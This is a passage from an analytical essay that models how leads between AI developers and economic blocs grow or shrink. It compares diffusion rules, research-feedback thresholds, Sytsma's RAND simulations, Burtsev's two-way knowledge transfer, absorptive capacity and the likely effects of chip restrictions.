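Dividing by A_F shows that the follower grows at a + δ(A_L/A_F − 1). The capability ratio stops changing when this equals g, so the resting ratio is

A_L/A_F = 1 + (g − a)/δ

The leader takes ln(A_L/A_F)/g months to multiply its capability by that ratio, so the calendar lag is

lag = ln(1 + (g − a)/δ)/g

With the gap in logarithms, the follower's growth rate is a + δ ln(A_L/A_F). Setting this equal to g gives a resting log gap of (g − a)/δ, and the leader needs

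lag = (g − a)/(δg)

months to cover it. This is the constant-speed model again, with the logarithm of capability in place of capability.

The table compares the two rules using the worked example, with each unit taken as 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. The follower's own research therefore gives about 2 percent growth a month, and δ is still 0.133.

| Leader's growth rate per month | Ratio, gap in levels | Lag, gap in levels | Ratio, gap in logs | Lag, gap in logs |
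|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.6 | 4.7 months | 1.8 | 6.0 months |
| 20 percent | 2.4 | 4.3 months | 3.9 | 6.8 months |
| 40 percent | 3.9 | 3.4 months | 17 | 7.1 months |
| 80 percent | 6.9 | 2.4 months | 355 | 7.3 months |

At 10 percent growth, the two rules give similar results. At 80 percent, the leader is seven times as capable as the follower if catch-up depends on the gap in levels, and 355 times as capable if it depends on the gap in logarithms. As the leader's growth speeds up over this range, the lag shrinks under the first rule and rises slowly towards its ceiling of 1/δ under the second. A modeller could present either column as the effect of faster AI research on the lead, without having changed any parameter.

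The difference comes from how much diffusion each rule gives a follower that is very far behind. If the follower has a hundredth of the leader's capability, diffusion under the rule in levels adds 99δ times the follower's present capability each month, or about thirteen times. Under the rule in logarithms, it adds δ times ln 100, a growth rate of about 61 percent a month. The rule in levels also puts a limit on catch-up time, which the rule in logarithms does not. Under the rule in levels, a follower starting from practically nothing would catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing in under 17 months. That is hard to believe of a developer with no trained staff and few chips, and it counts against using this rule for wide gaps.

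In Gan's model, the follower closes a share of the gap in levels on an index. Research productivity rises by the same percentage with each step of the index, and tenfold from bottom to top, so the index is a logarithmic scale of research productivity. Gan's diffusion term therefore follows the rule in levels on the index itself, but the rule in logarithms if AI is measured by the research it can do.

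Benhabib and Spiegel also consider measuring the gap as a share of the leader's level:

follower's growth rate = a + δ(1 − A_F/A_L)

The bracket cannot exceed one, so diffusion adds at most δ to the follower's growth. If the leader grows faster than a + δ, the follower's capability as a fraction of the leader's goes to zero. In the example this happens once the leader's growth passes about 15 percent a month. At 10 percent the follower still keeps up, with the leader 2.5 times as capable and about nine months ahead. When the two economists fitted both versions to productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, the data supported this one over the rule in levels. Countries catching up over decades are a poor stand-in for AI developers, but the finding undercuts the idea that followers always end up growing as fast as the leader. Whether a follower keeps up depends on how much knowledge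 it can absorb, which their model ties to education.

These rules are hard to tell apart when the race is close. When the leader is 5 percent ahead, the gap is 0.050 as a share of the follower's level, 0.049 in logarithms and 0.048 as a share of the leader's level. When the leader is ten times as capable, these figures are 9, 2.3 and 0.9. Fitting δ while the developers are close together would therefore give almost the same value under every rule, but depending on the rule, the forecast could be a shrinking lag, a stable lag or a follower left behind forever.

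## Research feedback against diffusion: when a gap feeds itself

When both developers work at constant speeds, as in the simplest form of Gan's equation, diffusion always makes the gap settle at a finite size. Research feedback can prevent this, because a larger lead speeds up the leader, which widens the lead further. Some models use an equation for the gap itself, in which research feedback widens it and diffusion narrows it.

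Let G be the log gap, ln(A_L/A_F). Suppose each developer's growth rate rises by r whenever the logarithm of its capability rises by one, and the follower also gains δG from diffusion:

leader's growth rate = c + r ln A_L

follower's growth rate = c + r ln A_F + δG

Subtracting the follower's rate from the leader's leaves

dG/dt = (r − δ)G

The constant c, which stands for anything that speeds up both developers equally, drops out. The lead grows if r exceeds δ and shrinks if δ exceeds r. With r at 0.3 a year and δ at 0.2, the log gap doubles every seven years. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio, so a leader that is 1.65 times as capable as the follower becomes 2.7 times as capable after seven years, 7.4 times after fourteen and 55 times after twenty-one. If δ is 0.4 instead, the log gap halves every seven years.

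Research feedback has to be quite strong for r to be positive. r equals the elasticity used by Cunningham and colleagues minus one, multiplied by the growth rate. An elasticity of 1.5 and growth of 60 percent a year give an r of 0.3, while an elasticity below one makes r negative. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that feedback has been below the self-sustaining level since early 2025, though rising. Feedback counts towards r only if the leader keeps it to itself. A follower that can use the leader's best model for its own research, as in Whitfill's example, gets the same help.

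If the elasticity stays above one, r rises as growth speeds up. For example, in the accelerating race dA/dt = A²/60, the growth rate and r both equal A/60 a month. If diffusion is 13.3 percent a month, it is stronger than feedback while two developers close together are below capability 8, so the lead shrinks. The leader reaches capability 8 after about 52 months, and the lead starts to grow soon afterwards. In any race that keeps accelerating like this, feedback eventually becomes stronger than diffusion unless AI speeds up diffusion too.

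The threshold is less dramatic when r and δ are nearly equal. Suppose the leader also has a constant advantage s in its growth rate, perhaps from extra compute:

dG/dt = s + (r − δ)G

Below the threshold, the gap settles at s/(δ − r). With s at 0.1 and δ at 0.4, the leader ends up 1.28 times as capable as the follower if r is zero, 2.7 times if r is 0.3, and 148 times if r is 0.38. In the last case, the gap takes 35 years to cover half the distance to its final level. If the developers start out equal, the leader is 2.5 times as capable after ten years when r is 0.38, and 3.0 times when r is 0.42. The two races would be hard to tell apart in the first decade, even though the gap eventually settles when r is 0.38 and grows without limit when r is 0.42.

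### RAND's model of two economic blocs

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* applies this kind of equation to the log gaps between a leading and a following bloc. The technology gap x measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap z measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. Once any early head start has faded, the two gaps obey

dx/dt = λx·x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λz·z

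The coefficient λx plays the role of r − δ. If nothing else affected the technology gap, a value of −0.14 a year would halve it in about five years, while a positive value would make it grow on its own. The coefficient λz plays the same role for the deployment gap and is always negative here, because followers imitate and the leader's market fills up. The other two coefficients link the gaps. The first, β, is the rate at which the leader learns to improve its AI by running it at scale, and the second, ρ, is the rate at which better AI leads to wider use.

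The lead can diverge in two ways. If λx is above zero, it diverges whatever the other coefficients are. If λx is below zero, it still diverges when

βρ > λx·λz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which exceeds the 0.04 product of λx and λz. When both gaps equal 1, diffusion takes 0.2 a year off each gap while feedback from the other gap adds 0.3, so both grow by 10 percent a year.

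| β and ρ, each | βρ | Growth of both gaps per year | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −10 percent | Halves every 7 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | Stays constant |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 10 percent | Doubles every 7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 70 percent | Doubles every year |

The last row uses the values Sytsma chose to illustrate a "development flywheel". In that row, the follower keeps learning from the leader, but the leader learns faster from its own deployment. An observer who measured only how quickly individual discoveries spread would expect the follower to catch up.

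Hardware can slow this loop. In the model, a bloc cannot benefit from deployment that it lacks the chips and data centres to run. When hardware is scarce, the leader's learning depends on the hardware gap, which grows as the leader invests its extra income. If μ is the strength of that reinvestment, λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, and capital markets respond quickly, the lead diverges when

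βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx and λh at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still diverges, but it doubles every four and a half years instead of every year. If μ falls below about 0.036, the lead closes. Sytsma's range for μ, 0.003 to 0.1, represents spending 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure, so the threshold is near 3.6 percent of GDP.

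Reinvestment probably causes less divergence between two companies than between two economic blocs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for research mostly with investors' money rather than revenue. A trailing company that persuades investors can buy hardware that its own sales would never cover, which would be much harder for an entire economic bloc.

### Four thousand simulated races

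Nobody knows most of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew each one independently and uniformly at random from a wide range and simulated 4,000 races, each covering 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, with 500 runs for each combination. The ranges were −0.30 to 0.50 for λx, −0.36 to −0.09 for λz, and 0 to 1 for β and ρ, which have no historical precedent.

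Sytsma counts a run as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's by year 20. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Capital adjustment | Lead closes | Lead diverges, under 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 percent | 33.8 percent | 45.8 percent |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 percent | 37.6 percent | 38.8 percent |
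| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 percent | 16.4 percent | 62.0 percent |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 percent | 21.4 percent | 58.4 percent |

A longer head start produces more extreme leads but hardly changes how many runs diverge, because the coefficients alone determine whether a gap grows. Divergence can be mild. In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold lead, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

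Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 had λx above zero, another 80 came from hardware reinvestment, and two came from the deployment loop alone. Given Sytsma's ranges, the deployment loop's inequality, βρ > λx·λz, holds in about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λx, but the loop rarely produces an extreme lead because those leaders usually run short of hardware as deployment grows. Extreme leads also take longer to develop without research feedback. In a plain-language summary, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years when λx is positive and 14.5 when it is not.

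These results, including the finding that most races diverge, depend largely on how far the range for λx extends above zero. A uniform draw between −0.30 and 0.50 is positive 62.5 percent of the time, and every positive draw diverges. About 2,500 runs would therefore have diverged because of the sign of λx alone, and 78 percent of them reached 100-fold. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, slightly under half diverged and about 5 percent reached 100-fold.

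Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.5 on Forethought's work on automated AI research. Software progress equivalent to doubling compute every six months gives a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If automation makes progress four times as fast, the leader's growth rate rises by 4.2. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for technology quality and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead after diffusion, which leaves 0.53.

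Little evidence supports either the quarter or the half. A more basic problem is that the calculation treats a fixed advantage in growth rate as if it were λx. The fixed advantage would widen the log gap by 0.53 every year. But λx multiplies the gap, so a λx of 0.5 widens a log gap of 1 by 0.5 a year and a log gap of 4 by 2 a year. A fixed advantage belongs in the constant s, and the gap would then settle with any net diffusion. The leader's extra speed might well increase with its lead, but Forethought's figures for the speed-up do not show that.

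The lower limit may also be too cautious about diffusion. It rests on studies of how fast research capital becomes obsolete, typically about 15 percent a year, rather than how fast a rival learns. Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month is about 1.3 a year, more than four times the fastest catch-up in the RAND simulations. At an elasticity of two, a leader facing diffusion that fast would have to double its capability every six and a half months before its lead began to grow. Gan's rate rests on forecasters' judgments only about AI capability, so it does not refute Sytsma's range for whole economies, but it suggests the range is a poor guide to a race between two AI developers.

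### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction. At medium strength it lowers λx by 0.04, cuts β and μ by a fifth each and makes hardware shortages more constraining. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses standards and procurement rules to limit where the leader can deploy its AI. At medium strength it lowers ρ by a fifth, β by a tenth and λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy makes changes half as large, and the strong version makes them 1.5 times as large.

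The table gives the percentage of extreme runs that each policy kept below 100-fold until year 20.

| Policy | Strength | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

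Sytsma concludes that leads based on research feedback resist intervention. But even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5, so most positive values stay positive. The result therefore depends as much on the size of the policy as on the source of the lead. If the follower learned from the leader fast enough to lower λx by 0.3, the gap might stop feeding itself in many of these runs, but Sytsma did not test a change that large. In the gap equation, such a change would have the same effect on the technology gap whether the follower learned more or slowed the leader down.

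Acting earlier helped under both policies, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of the feedback-driven runs from becoming extreme if it began early enough. Part of the benefit of acting earlier is arithmetic. Suppose the log income gap grows at 30 percent a year and a policy reduces that to 24 percent. If the policy begins when the leader is five times as rich, the gap reaches 100-fold 4.4 years later instead of 3.5, a delay of 0.9 years. If it begins when the leader is twice as rich, the delay is 1.6 years, because the slower growth lasts longer.

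### If catch-up strengthens with the gap

All these runs hold the coefficients constant for 20 years, so catch-up grows only in proportion to the gap. In footnote 8, Sytsma considers a follower whose catch-up rate rises with the gap. Fewer races would then diverge, and in those that did, the gap would approach a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. According to an appendix, the rate could plausibly rise this way because imitation brings larger gains when the leader is far ahead, while a follower near the frontier has less to copy and finds copying harder.

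To see the effect, keep r at 0.3 and let the diffusion rate be 0.2 + 0.05G. The gap equation becomes

dG/dt = (0.1 − 0.05G)G

At first the lead grows almost as if δ were constant. As the lead grows, diffusion strengthens until it matches the feedback at a log gap of 2, where the leader is 7.4 times as capable as the follower. The table shows the capability ratio, starting from a log gap of 0.2.

| Year | Constant diffusion rate of 0.2 | Diffusion rate that rises with the gap |
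|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 56 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 55,000 | 5.6 |

Feedback still beats diffusion when the gap is small, so the leader pulls away. How far it gets depends on how quickly the diffusion rate rises with the gap, as described in the footnote. If the rate rises by 0.01 for each unit of the log gap instead of 0.05, the ratio settles at about 22,000. If it rises by 0.1, the ratio settles at 2.7. To keep the ratio below 100 in this example, the diffusion rate only has to reach 0.3 by the time the gap is that wide. A race that started with a λx of 0.5 would need a much larger increase, of 0.5 a year.

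The footnote therefore undermines the idea of an endless lead more than that of an enormous one. Sytsma did not rerun the simulations with stronger catch-up, so the results don't show how many of the 2,024 extreme runs would remain.

The rule in levels already has the property the footnote describes, because it makes diffusion rise much faster than the log gap. With r at 0.3 and δ at 0.2, the leader stops pulling away when it is only 2.1 times as capable as the follower.

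Diffusion can also weaken relative to the gap, as it does under the rule that measures the gap as a share of the leader's level. With r at 0.3 and δ at 0.4, a follower catches up if the leader starts less than 1.8 times as capable and falls behind permanently if the leader starts further ahead. The size of the initial lead therefore decides the outcome, unlike in Sytsma's linear model.

### When knowledge flows both ways

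Spillover has so far run only from leader to follower. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev lets improvements pass in both directions and asks whether they sustain further improvements. For a single developer, the answer depends on a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how fast research gets harder as capability rises. If a is 2, χ is one half and σ is 1.25, R is 0.8, so each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect fades. If R is above one, each gain leads to a larger one.

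With two developers, four such numbers form a matrix. Suppose each developer alone has an R of 0.8, the transfer from leader to follower is c, and the transfer back is b.

| | From the leader | From the follower |
|---|---|---|
| To the leader | 0.8 | b |
| To the follower | c | 0.8 |

Burtsev shows that the pair is self-sustaining when the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. The eigenvalue is the factor by which gains eventually multiply from one round of research to the next, and here it equals 0.8 + √(bc). The condition is therefore

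bc > (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.8) = 0.04

If b and c are both 0.3, the eigenvalue is 1.1, and the two developers together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If knowledge leaks only from leader to follower, b is zero, so the product bc is also zero and the eigenvalue stays at 0.8 however large the leak.

We can see how this works by giving the leader one more unit of capability than it would otherwise have had and tracing what remains of that unit after each round.

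| Round | Leader, two-way transfer | Follower, two-way transfer | Leader, one-way leak | Follower, one-way leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leak helps the follower for several rounds, but nothing flows back to renew the leader's gain, so both gains fade. Even a small return flow can change this. If c is 0.8, any b above 0.05 makes the pair self-sustaining. A leader that learns a little from a rival's published work could therefore be part of a joint acceleration while believing that it gives away far more than it receives.

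The condition has the same form as Sytsma's condition for the deployment loop, but meeting it affects the lead differently. Sytsma's equations multiply gaps, so instability makes the lead grow. Burtsev's multiply improvements at each developer, so instability can speed both up together. With b and c at 0.3, the sum of the two developers' extra capabilities grows by a tenth each round while the difference between them halves. Transfer makes the pair self-sustaining and also shrinks the difference. For the difference to grow, each developer's own reproduction number would have to exceed one plus the transfer, for example 1.5 against a transfer of 0.3. This is the same comparison as between r and δ, except that transfer runs both ways.

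Burtsev also simulated networks of three developers. In a network of closed laboratories, one was just able to sustain its own progress and they shared little, so their capabilities slowly drew apart. In an open network, none could sustain progress alone but they shared a great deal. The first open developer took 2.8 years to go from a threshold for human-level AI to one for superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the first closed laboratory. The open network was faster even though Burtsev gave it a fifth less research effort and a longer delay between a gain and its effect on research. Burtsev assumed the transfer strengths and both thresholds, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast dates.

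Feedback can also weaken as a developer advances. In Burtsev's simulations, research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current methods: σ is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to that limit. If a is 6 and almost all gains reach the next model, R is about 3(1 − x), which falls below one once the developer is more than two thirds of the way to the limit. The leader reaches that point first, so its feedback weakens while the follower's is still strong, and the lead can shrink even without diffusion. A new architecture can raise the limit and restart the feedback, but it gives the leader a new advantage only until the follower can use it too.

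## When the follower must be able to use what it learns

A new architecture is of little use to a developer that cannot test it, adapt it to its own code or afford to train with it. Gan's diffusion term leaves this out, because it closes a fixed share of the gap each month regardless of how many researchers and chips the follower has. In the worked example, where the leader moves at one unit a month, a follower that stopped all its own research would only go from 6 months behind to 7.5.

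Economists who study firms call the missing factor absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research both to make discoveries and to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning their first programming language.

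Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restate the 1989 equation in a compact form:

useful knowledge = x + βγ(x)X

Here x is the firm's own research, X is its rivals' research, and β is the value of a unit of absorbed research relative to a unit of the firm's own. The firm can absorb a fraction γ of its rivals' research, where γ lies between zero and one and rises with x.

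How steeply γ rises with x depends on the kind of knowledge. If the knowledge is complex, unwritten or meant for some other purpose, a firm absorbs less of it, but extra research helps more. If anybody could use it without expertise, γ would not depend on x. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, borrows the phrase "manna from heaven" for knowledge that a firm gets without any effort to learn it. In Gan's equation, everything that diffuses from the leader reaches the follower this way.

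### Adding or multiplying

Suppose a follower advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, and then its own research falls by half. If diffusion does not depend on that research, the follower still advances 0.9 units a month. If diffusion is proportional to it, both contributions halve and the follower advances only 0.5.

These are the two ends of a range. Grünfeld uses a formula that covers the cases in between. Without any manna from heaven, it is

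absorbed fraction = bx/(1 + bx)

where b measures how well research builds the ability to learn. Each extra unit of research raises the fraction by less than the one before. The table applies the formula to the same follower, starting from different absorbed fractions.

| Absorbed fraction at first | Absorbed fraction after own research halves | Progress per month after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 0.54 |
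| 50 percent | 33 percent | 0.63 |
| 80 percent | 67 percent | 0.77 |
| 95 percent | 90 percent | 0.86 |

A follower that already absorbs nearly everything has spare capacity, so the additive form describes it well. If a follower absorbs little, cutting its own research reduces what it absorbs almost proportionally.

There is fairly good evidence that doing their own research helps firms learn, but it does not show where AI developers fall in this table. Cohen and Levinthal studied research spending in 1,719 business units of 318 American firms in the 1970s. They expected firms to spend more where useful outside knowledge was plentiful and hard to absorb. Spending rose with the relevance of basic sciences, whose findings firms must adapt to their own needs, but not with the relevance of the applied sciences as a group. This test is indirect because it measures what firms spent, not what they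 learned. Leahy and Neary find a study by Wakelin more persuasive. Wakelin classified exporting firms as innovators or non-innovators and found, in separate data, that other firms' research helped the innovators' exports more than the non-innovators'.

*R&D/Returns Causality* questions the usual statistical test, which checks whether a firm's research pays better when its rivals do more research. The test usually finds that it does, but it is unclear what a firm doing half of an industry's research could learn from rivals doing 5 percent each. Some firms may simply be better at research, in which case the test would partly measure that ability.

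Leahy and Neary also object to the equation itself, because the absorbed fraction doesn't depend on how much there is to absorb. A team that can follow half of ten discoveries a month could also follow half of a thousand. They discuss an alternative by Kamien and Zang:

usable rival research = (1 − d) x^d X^(1 − d)

where d, between zero and one, is the difficulty of absorption. If d is one half and the leader's research quadruples while the follower's stays the same, usable research only doubles, so the absorbed fraction halves. If both quadruple their research, the fraction stays the same. Cohen and Levinthal make a similar point in words: the faster a field produces knowledge, the more staff a firm needs to keep up. A leader that automates research before its follower does would therefore become harder to learn from, even with no change in its secrecy.

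### Predicting the effect of chip restrictions

The forecast depends heavily on whether a chip restriction slows only the follower's own research or also slows diffusion. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which the follower starts six units behind and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month.

| Restriction | Lag once the gap settles | Catch-up time if the leader halts at once |
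|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| Own research halves, diffusion rate unchanged | 6.8 months | 16.5 months |
| Own research and diffusion rate both halve | 13.5 months | 24 months |

In the additive case, a government that halved the follower's research speed would extend its lead by about three weeks. If the follower's absorption fell in proportion to its research speed, the lead would grow by seven and a half months. Under Gan's square-root rule, halving the follower's research speed would require taking away three quarters of its compute.

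A high diffusion share therefore means different things in the two models. If 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader, chip controls can affect only the other 20 percent in the additive model, but they can affect all of the follower's progress in the multiplicative model.

The multiplicative model also removes the additive model's near-tie between chip restrictions and better security. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, cutting research by 1 percent lowers both terms, adding 1 percent of the whole catch-up time, or 0.12 months. Cutting diffusion by 1 percent still adds only 0.06 months. So the chip restriction adds more time per percentage point whatever the raw lead, though it could still be the more expensive policy.

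A restricted follower could also change what its researchers work on. Benhabib and Spiegel consider an economy that can assign skilled people to either innovation or imitation. If the returns to each are proportional to the number of people doing it, everyone should imitate while the economy is far behind and innovate once it is close. An AI developer that lost half its chips could likewise drop its original projects and keep copying at nearly the old rate. Its progress would then be closer to the additive forecast, at least until it had no original work left to drop.

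### A ceiling on catch-up

Benhabib and Spiegel's rule that measures the gap as a share of the leader's level, known as the logistic rule, builds absorptive capacity into diffusion in another way. With s for the most that spillover can add, it is

follower's growth rate = a + s(1 − A_F/A_L)

Suppose the follower's own research gives it a growth rate a of 0.05 a month, and s is 0.2. If the leader grows at 0.10 a month, the follower keeps pace once spillover adds the other 0.05. This happens when the follower has three quarters of the leader's capability, which is a stable leader-to-follower ratio of 1.33.

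If the leader grows at 0.30 instead, the follower keeps falling further behind however large the gap, because its growth can never exceed 0.25. Starting from a ratio of 1.33, the leader is 5.7 times as capable as the follower after one year, 14 times after two and 103 times after five. The calendar lag also grows, eventually by one month every six months. Under the rule in levels, the same numbers would give a stable ratio of 2.25.

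To see why the follower loses contact, rewrite the spillover term as

s × (A_F/A_L) × (A_L/A_F − 1)

Without the middle factor, this is the rule in levels. The middle factor is the ratio of the follower's capability to the leader's, and it acts as the fraction absorbed. The table shows the capability that diffusion adds each month under each rule, as a percentage of the leader's level.

| Follower's capability relative to the leader's | Rule in levels | Logistic rule |
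|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 percent | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 percent | 18.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 percent | 19.8 | 0.2 |

A follower at 10 percent of the leader's level has nine times as much to learn as one at 90 percent, but absorbs only one-ninth as large a share of it, so both gain the same amount. Diffusion adds the most when the follower is at half the leader's level. Below that, the further the follower falls behind, the less capability it gains from the leader, whereas in Sytsma's footnote, catch-up strengthens as the gap widens.

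Benhabib and Spiegel connect the choice of rule to the cost of copying. If copying keeps getting cheaper as the follower falls behind, with no lower limit, the follower always ends up advancing as fast as the leader. If the cost never drops below some minimum, a follower whose budget is too small for the leader's pace falls behind permanently. For an AI developer, the minimum might be the cost of the compute for an experiment large enough to show whether a method works.

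Their country data contain an example of such a threshold. They let both a and s rise with education, and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling among adults in 1960 for its productivity to grow as fast as America's. Of the 27 countries below that line, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. The threshold had risen to 1.95 years by 1995, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Countries can therefore rise above the threshold by building up their own capacity, though this took many of them decades.

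The same reasoning suggests that a chip restriction could have a threshold. With the leader growing at 0.10, we can reduce the follower's research capacity, first with s unchanged and then with s falling in the same proportion as a.

| Research capacity left to the follower | Stable ratio if only own research falls | Stable ratio if spillover falls too |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.33 | 1.33 |
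| 80 percent | 1.43 | 1.6 |
| 60 percent | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| 45 percent | 1.63 | 7.2 |
| 40 percent | 1.67 | None, the ratio grows without limit |

The first 20 percent cut barely changes the ratio in either column. In the last column, the follower keeps up with 50 percent of the research capacity but never does with 40 percent. A government that judged its policy by the effect of mild restrictions would therefore badly underestimate the effect of strict ones. Under the square-root rule, however, 40 percent of the research capacity corresponds to 16 percent of the compute, so the follower would have to lose more than four fifths of its chips.

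### What an AI developer needs in order to absorb

An AI developer needs compute to test a borrowed method and train with it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, asks whether companies with about a tenth of a frontier developer's compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. Two of its examples are the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did in 2025. The two companies still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the testing even when they copy. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

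Compute also limits how much one model can learn from another. Epoch AI compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 after distillation from the larger DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the teacher scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. The smallest student came much closer to the teacher on MATH, a set of easier problems, where it scored 83.9 percent against the teacher's 97.3. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

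Skilled staff are the part of absorptive capacity that economists have studied most. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could simply buy absorptive capacity, because a new recruit with valuable knowledge needs colleagues who understand it and know how the firm works. They also described "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which discoveries matter. It then sees no reason to start again, and starting again becomes more expensive the longer it waits.

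Staff can also move to the leader. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) describes the same process among American states, where education raises growth partly by attracting skilled workers to states that are already advanced. This migration accounted for nearly 40 percent of the effect. If a follower lost its best people to the leader, both its s and its a would fall.

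But a small team with modest resources can sometimes reconstruct a great deal. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from little more than an outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, some with several times less compute.

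### If AI does the absorbing

AI systems that do research could make this kind of reconstruction routine. Cohen and Levinthal argued from psychology that learning what others know and solving new problems take much the same skills. If this is also true of AI, systems good enough to make discoveries will be good at working out how a rival made its own. A follower's AI may not need to match the leader's, since the follower already knows which methods work. Shortages of skilled staff would then matter much less, and the follower might absorb nearly everything it could observe.

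However, AI researchers run on the same chips that the follower needs for experiments and training. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to speed up their research by running more copies of the best models than their competitors can. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. Automation would also make absorption depend more on compute and less on people, so a chip restriction that once left a follower's engineers free to study the leader's work would slow that study too.

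Both effects fit into Grünfeld's formula. Better AI raises b, because the same amount of research builds more ability to learn, while x comes to depend more on chips. Suppose a follower absorbs half of the available knowledge, and better AI then quadruples b. The fraction it absorbs rises to 80 percent. If a chip restriction then halves its research, the fraction drops to 67 percent. The restriction could therefore substantially reduce the share of knowledge the follower absorbs and still leave that share higher than it was before AI improved.

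### Methods that need scale

A follower can understand a method and still gain little from it. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the Transformer architecture behind most language models, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Suppose a method gives no benefit at a certain scale but doubles effective compute for every tenfold increase above it. A leader training at 100 times that scale gains a factor of four, and a follower at 10 times gains a factor of two. The gap in effective compute grows from tenfold to twentyfold, even if the follower adopts the method immediately.

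A spillover term that closes part of the gap cannot represent a case where the transfer of knowledge widens it. A modeller could instead let the benefit of each method depend on the follower's compute. The follower could keep a method until its training runs were large enough to use it, so its lag on such methods would equal its lag in compute. A chip restriction would lengthen that lag, but better security at the leading company would not.

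Some methods work differently. One that saves every developer the same percentage of compute leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, and distillation helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI concludes, on what it calls limited evidence, that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might let them. If most future gains grow with scale, better AI researchers will help a follower understand the leader's work long before the follower can benefit from it.

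## Shared progress, released models and one-off leaks

A follower learns some things from results published by universities, open-source projects and other companies. The leader uses these results too, so they advance both developers. A term that closes a fixed share of the gap each month describes this shared progress badly. It also describes released models and theft badly, because released models pass on only what the leader has chosen to sell, and theft can close the whole gap at once.

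### Progress that both developers share

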